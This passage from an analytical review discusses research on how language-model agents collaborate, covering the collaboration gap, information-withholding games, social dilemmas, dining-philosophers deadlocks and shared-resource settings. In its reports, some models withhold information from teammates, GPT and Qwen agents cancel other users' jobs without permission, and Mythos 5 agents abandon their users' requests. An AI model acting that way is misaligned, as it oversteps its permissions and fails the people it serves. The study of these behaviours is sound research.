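The first part of the gap is the drop in score from having to combine the pieces, and the second is the further drop from having to do so with somebody else. For Sun and colleagues' tasks, the first part was only 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second part made up 80–86% of the gap. *The Collaboration Gap* uses the same control, and most models passed it.

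Sun and colleagues also checked several other explanations for the second part:

- Running out of turns explains little. About 4% of conversations reached the limit of 50 exchanges, and leaving them out reduced the average loss only from 28.1% to 27.4%.
- Longer conversations aren't necessarily worse. The prompt that recovered some of the loss also made the text per conversation 43% longer.
- An unequal chance to revise explains little. The solo model got one extra pass to check its answer, which raised the score by 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made almost no difference for GPT-5 or GPT-4o mini.

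These checks don't cover putting a map into words. In one failed conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls on its own map with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner's map showed no walls, so the partner couldn't spot the mistake, and the two agreed on a route based on walls that weren't there. A single model with both maps never has to describe either. The study therefore counts this error as a loss from collaboration, although a model might make the same error while copying out a map for its own use.

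Researchers could measure how much describing the maze lowers performance by having one model describe each half and giving only the descriptions to a fresh copy. If that copy did as badly as the pair, the descriptions would be the problem. If it did well, the problem would be how the two agents used each other's messages.

Wu and colleagues control for conversation in another way. Nearly every test in their benchmark has a matching version in which the model works with a scripted teammate who behaves well. This version involves much the same messages and the same chances to make mistakes. All 19 models passed most of the matching versions, and their scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused a problem. Conversation alone therefore doesn't make these models fail, and most of the points they lose depend on how they handle a difficult partner.

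Teams and solo models can also differ in how much computation they use. *MAC-Bench* (2026) deals with this by giving a single agent and each of four multi-agent systems the same limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

Even in a well-controlled comparison, the gap between solo and paired scores can understate a collaborative deficit, because a partner can also help. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the same models alone on Sun and colleagues' constraint puzzles, perhaps because a second agent caught mistakes. If a partner's checking adds ten points and poor communication takes away ten, the scores show no gap despite the deficit.

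Anthropic found that agents may do no worse in a team than alone when they don't depend on each other's work. It had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and discuss their findings on a shared forum. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its finds were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. An agent could miss a flaw without spoiling anyone else's work, unlike in a maze task where each agent sees half the maze and one agent's misreading ruins the whole route.

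### Groups of people lose something too

People also do worse when they have to pool scattered facts, as in a hidden-profile task. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. It also found that groups with scattered facts find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full information. Doing worse on a hidden-profile task therefore doesn't show that a player lacks an ability that people have.

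The size of the loss is more informative. In the HiddenBench experiment, people scored 60.4% when they had all the facts and 38.5% after discussion, keeping 64% of their full-information score. GPT-4.1 fell from 73.3% to 23.3%, keeping 32%. It lost 28 percentage points more than people did on the same tasks, which is evidence of a collaborative weakness. But the comparison covers only three tasks and one model from early 2025, and people chatted for 15 minutes while the model had to keep each message to a sentence or two.

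The best newer models may have caught up with people. Mythos 5 groups kept about 85% of a nearly perfect solo score in Anthropic's experiment, a larger share than people kept in HiddenBench. But Anthropic's tasks were different and had two options instead of three, so this doesn't show that Mythos 5 pools facts better than people. Testing Mythos 5 on the three tasks that people have already done would be a simple way to find out.

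The idea of studying collaboration through mazes comes from 1980s experiments with pairs of people, but neither *The Collaboration Gap* nor Sun and colleagues tested people on their own versions, so there is no human score to compare with. Two strangers who each held half a map might also mix up rows and columns. People might notice the confusion sooner, as *The Collaboration Gap* assumes when it describes collaboration as natural to humans, but its experiment doesn't test this.

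## Inability, unwillingness and the rules of interaction

A team can score below its solo baseline because its members can't work together, because they won't, or because the rules would make the task hard for anyone. Researchers can test premise 4, which excludes the last two explanations, by changing the reward for helping or the number of messages allowed and checking whether the score changes.

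A coalition score alone can't distinguish inability from unwillingness, because a joint result usually takes both skill and willingness. Suppose a coalition succeeds only if one agent works out what its partner needs, with probability a, and then provides it, with probability w. The chance of success is a × w, so an agent with a = 0.9 and w = 0.5 succeeds 45% of the time, as does an agent with a = 0.5 and w = 0.9. Repeating the test only makes the estimate of 45% more precise. To find out which probability is low, researchers have to fix one of them at 1 and see how the score changes.

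### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues did this with ten copies of a model in an imaginary company. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. The game lasts 20 rounds. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Each submitted task earns $10,000 and is replaced by a new one.

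Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and maximise the total revenue. A selfish agent would have no reason either to help or to refuse. A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits at once completes about 204 tasks.

In one version of the game, a program sends out all the requests, so the agents mainly decide whether to answer. In another, a program answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of 204. The last column, which isn't from the paper, multiplies the two versions' scores. The result should be roughly the score in the ordinary game if asking and answering are separate steps, like a and w.

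| Model | Ordinary game | Program asks | Program answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 4.3 |

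Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. It does well when it only has to answer, and badly when it has to ask and submit. o3 shows the reverse pattern. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini can do the work but withhold information.

The product is within 10 points of the ordinary score for six of the eight models, but it is far too low for o3-mini and GPT-5 mini. If these models only withheld information, having a program make the requests should not have lowered their scores. But o3-mini's score fell by two thirds and GPT-5 mini's by half. GPT-5 mini answered a larger share of requests in that version, 65.0% compared with 45.4%. Both models handled their own tasks worse. In the ordinary game, o3-mini submitted 95.4% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, but only 60.7% when the program made the requests. The many automatic requests may have distracted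 the agents from everything else, which would be a failure of competence in a test meant to isolate willingness.

The agents also wrote private notes each round, and the researchers searched these for talk of withholding or bargaining. They found it in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5 mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. In the runs that supplied the notes, o3-mini completed only 27 tasks on average, even though its notes almost never mentioned withholding or bargaining.

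The case against o3 is stronger, but one of its notes suggests a misunderstanding: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." o3 would still have had the information after sending it. An agent that treats sending information as losing it has a reason to withhold it, and may need a clearer explanation of the rules more than a better motive.

Even a little withholding also greatly reduces the total in this game. If agents answer 60% of requests, as o3 did, and only one agent holds each piece, all four pieces for a task arrive in the same round only 13% of the time. The low total therefore makes o3 look more obstructive than it was.

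### A protocol and a bonus

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they added a protocol to the prompt instructing agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as possible. In the other, they paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. They report that protocols roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, while the bonus helped models that lacked cooperation.

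| Model | What the first experiment suggested | Change with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Withholds | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5 mini | Withholds | +99% | +75% |
| o3-mini | Withholds | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Some of both problems | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Both problems | +64% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Can't carry out the task | +21% | +10% |

Only o3 clearly fits that summary's claim about the bonus. GPT-5 mini was the model whose output doubled with the protocol, but the researchers had classified it as withholding, based on their experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which should have benefited most from a protocol, gained only 21%. The protocol told agents to share and also told them how to organise their work, so either instruction could explain a gain.

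The bonus doesn't isolate willingness either. With it, o3 went from 34 tasks to 100, but the share of requests it answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. A payment for sending information gives an agent no new reason to submit its own tasks, which already earned $10,000 each. Perhaps the bonus made the purpose of the game clearer, or o3 spent less of its turn haggling.

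The experiment shows that models can lose much of a team's score for reasons other than inability, even when helping carries no penalty. That is a problem for premise 4 in any live game. But the models all date from 2025, and withholding wasn't universal even then, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored above 90% when the program made the requests.

### When selfishness pays

In a social dilemma, each player gains by being selfish, but everyone is worse off if all players are selfish. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. A model that defects in a single-round game is therefore following its instructions, and a low group total is no evidence that it can't cooperate.

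The researchers then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows the players' average gain, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | How it works | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreement | 7% |
| Reputation with long records | New partners each round; players see a partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
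| Reputation | New partners each round; players see only a partner's own record | 32% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | Players can let a mediator with a published plan move for them | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

A contract works by removing the incentive to defect. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector earns 1.5 instead of the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. Any transfer of more than 1 point has the same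 effect.

A mediator can bring about cooperation without payments. It might cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and defect for the one who does if only one does. A player who hands over its move then can't be exploited, and if both do, each gets 2.

Each model had to design and propose one of these contracts or mediators, then all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria under every added rule. The models could have rejected every contract and carried on as before.

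Contracts helped the models more than any other rule, which suggests that models are not especially bad at the reasoning that binding agreements require. This matters for coalition games, which depend on such agreements. But the games in the experiment have only two or three players, and nobody chooses a partner, so they test how well models agree on terms but not how well they decide whom to join.

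The average also obscures poor results from some models under contracts. On the same scale, where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. In a separate coordination game, contracts were the only added rule that failed to get GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B to the better outcome. A rule that removes the incentive to defect can still be too complicated for a weaker model to use.

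The reputation results look more like a reasoning problem. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Selfishness doesn't explain this well, since a selfish player who expects more rounds has reason to protect its own record. Giving the models longer records didn't help, although the difference between 32% and 23% is small compared with the margin of error.

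Earlier work had blamed selfish play on training models to reason. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The contributions grow by 60%, and the players in the group share the result equally. If all seven are in the same group, a player gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

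But reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same study, o3-mini contributed more tokens at higher reasoning effort (9.3 at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high), though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. In *CoopEval*, the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The prompts also differed, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models no goal.

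### Five philosophers and five forks

Rules can also cause failure among players who have no wish to exploit one another. The standard example in computer science is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965 to show how programs can block each other. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which each holds one fork and waits for another that will never come free.

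Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave each seat to a copy of the same model. On each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. The researchers also tested agents that moved at random. This table shows how often games ended in deadlock when the philosophers couldn't talk:

| Agent | Deadlock, all move at once | Deadlock, one moves at a time | Meals per step, all move at once |
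|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

Random agents do well at avoiding deadlock because they rarely all choose the same side. If each philosopher tosses a coin to choose its first fork, only two of the 32 possible combinations (all left and all right) cause deadlock, so the chance of deadlock on the first step is about 6%. Five identical models that all choose the left fork deadlock every time. Escape Room presents the same difficulty, since two copies of a model have to choose different roles.

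But agents can avoid deadlock without getting everyone fed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all served more meals per step than the random agents. The deadlock figures also include games that ran out of time before everyone had eaten enough. This happened to Claude Opus 4.5 when the philosophers took turns, because it waited too often.

The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

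- With one round of messages before each move, it still reached deadlock in 87% of games.
- With three rounds of messages, the rate fell to 0%, and with five rounds it was 5%.
- A prompt that told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also brought the rate to 0%.
- So did a prompt that told philosophers to vary their timing by sometimes waiting a turn or two.
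- With ten philosophers and no messages, the rate was 10%.

The odd-and-even rule works because it makes neighbours reach for the same fork first. With five philosophers, two pairs of neighbours each compete for a single fork, so two forks stay on the table and somebody can pick up a second.

The improvement with ten philosophers may have little to do with coordination. A true deadlock requires every fork to be in use while nobody holds two, which is less likely to happen by chance at a larger table. The random agents' deadlock rate fell as well.

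Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol determines the outcome and the model's capability does not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had very different results under the same protocol, and the researchers tried the new rules on only one model. But their experiment does show that changing the rules can eliminate a 90% failure rate in the same model.

### One agent for everyone or one each

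Forks are a simplified version of something agents increasingly have to share, such as a budget or a calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Their four settings involve everyday tasks that current models can handle. The scores below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that can message each other:

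| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers trying to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
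| Groups ordering food or booking trips | Orders that respect one user's special request | About twice the team's rate | About half |

The gap can reflect the agents' goals as well as their ability. The agents in a team serve different users, and the setup gives them no shared goal. An agent that defends its own user's minor job may be doing what its user wants while lowering the group's score.

A group score can even reward interfering with other users' work. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per game, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Games with such interference usually ended with a higher total, so a model that leaves other users' jobs alone can look like a worse collaborator.

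In that setting, the main problem was that nobody took charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the Claude teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than a single agent serving everyone. In the code setting, a leader, a stated order of priority and an early decision about which change to drop raised the score to 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well there without a leader when they knew the order of priority.

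Letting only a leader place group orders didn't help. When the researchers reran orders that had failed, Opus 5 respected the special request in 47.4% of them with a leader, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. The problem was timing, because other agents had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of games, but it had arrived in time to be read in only 47–67%. A leader can also order before reading its messages. When the program refused to accept an order until the agent had read all its waiting messages, the share of orders that respected the request rose to 73.1%.

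In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% when agents couldn't message each other directly and had to rely on shared patient notes and the calendar, compared with 69.5% when they could. The most effective remedy was a set of instructions that told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on facts they learned from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the team's score rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the 84.3% of a single agent without them.

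That gain probably has more to do with clinic policy than with collaboration. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, all with the stricter booking rule, and Opus 5's scores were within two points of each other. An agent working alone can also be too reluctant to displace a routine appointment, so part of the apparent team failure was a misjudgement that an agent could make without a team.

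### What recovery shows

In each of these experiments, the same model did much better under different rules. This suggests that the model already had the ability and the original rules kept it from showing. The game in which A, B and C divide 100 supports this interpretation. When the players bargain freely, they may never stop making offers. Under the random-proposer rule that Serrano describes, rational players agree to the first proposal, even though they are no better at bargaining than before.

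The reply is that most groups have to make their own rules. Colleagues who do nothing until a manager tells them who goes first lack something that other groups have. The collaborative part of the dining problem is working out who will take which fork. If the prompt assigns the forks, that part is already done, and each philosopher only has to follow an instruction. The same objection applies to Guo and colleagues' five-step prompt for forming coalitions.

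Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different remedies, depending on how much of the work the remedy does:

| Remedy | What it supplies | What the agents still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of messages | Time to talk | Who takes which fork |
| Contracts | A way to make promises binding | The terms, and which proposal to accept |
| Reading messages before ordering | Information at the right time | How to fit everyone's wishes into one order |
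| Bonus for sharing | A reason to help | What to ask for and when to submit |
| Odd-and-even rule for forks | The solution | Nothing beyond following it |
| Stated order of priority | Most of the solution | How to carry it out |

Recovery with extra time or enforceable promises is good evidence of ability, because the agents still had to find the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 90% deadlock to none this way, and the models in *CoopEval* wrote their own contracts. These results contradict the claim that models can't work out joint arrangements. Recovery with the odd-and-even rule shows only that the model can follow a rule.

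A narrower weakness remains, which is that models often fail to create for themselves the conditions under which they do well. In *DPBench*, the program made the philosophers talk before every move. The agents sharing a computing budget could also send messages, but most of the larger teams never got organised. Under the earlier definition, that failure is a deficit if a good result was within reach and the agents were trying to achieve it. It is less clear that they were trying, since each had its own user to serve.

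The newest models may be better at making their own rules of interaction. Anthropic gave several Mythos 5 agents conflicting instructions for the same codebase. The agents realised that the others weren't hostile, then proposed and ran a tournament to see whose version performed best. The losers gave up control of the code. Nobody had given the agents this procedure, so they did make their own rule. But this is a single case, and by accepting the result, the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. A more loyal agent might have refused, and an observer could then have mistaken its loyalty for an inability to compromise.

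### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare three conditions on the same task: no help, compulsory time to plan together, and a ready-made rule. The total gain from the rule then splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{rule}} - s_{\text{none}} = (s_{\text{talk}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{rule}} - s_{\text{talk}})$$

The first difference on the right is what the agents gain from the chance to find their own solution, and the second is what they gain only when they are given one. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided deadlock in 10% of games with no help, and in every game with either three rounds of messages or the odd-and-even rule, so the whole 90-point gain comes from the chance to talk.

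A fourth condition would make the planning time optional. If agents succeed when they have to plan but never choose to plan, they can solve the problem but don't recognize that they need to plan. That would be a real weakness in collaborative reasoning, though a program could easily work around it by requiring them to plan.

The dining philosophers problem is in many computing textbooks, so a model may remember a solution instead of finding one. Researchers could disguise the story and change the table so that the usual answers fail, for example by having some philosophers need three forks. They could also ask a single model to write a rule for five new agents to follow. If that rule works but five copies of the model can't agree on one, the difficulty is in reaching agreement. If the single model's rule also fails, the problem is ordinary reasoning.

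Testing willingness requires a cleaner version of the information game. The prompt should state that a sender keeps its copy of anything it shares, and the researchers should check that the agents understand this before play begins. They could limit the automatic requests to the number agents normally receive, so that answering doesn't crowd out other work. Some teams could get the bonus, others a protocol that doesn't mention sharing, and a third group both. A model that understands the rules and handles its own tasks well, but shares only when offered the bonus, is unwilling.

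*DPBench* and *Worse Together* also need results from human players for comparison. Five people who can't speak and have to move at the same time might deadlock nearly as often as GPT-5.2 does. If they did, the rules would explain its failures better than a deficit specific to language models would.

For coalition formation, A, B and C could divide their 100 under three arrangements. In the first, they bargain freely. In the second, the program imposes the random-proposer rule. In the third, they choose a procedure from a short list and use it. Only a comparison with people would show whether a model's failure to settle under free bargaining was unusual. A model that bargains well under the imposed rule but can't agree with the others on a procedure would have the specific weakness that the argument about recovery doesn't rule out.
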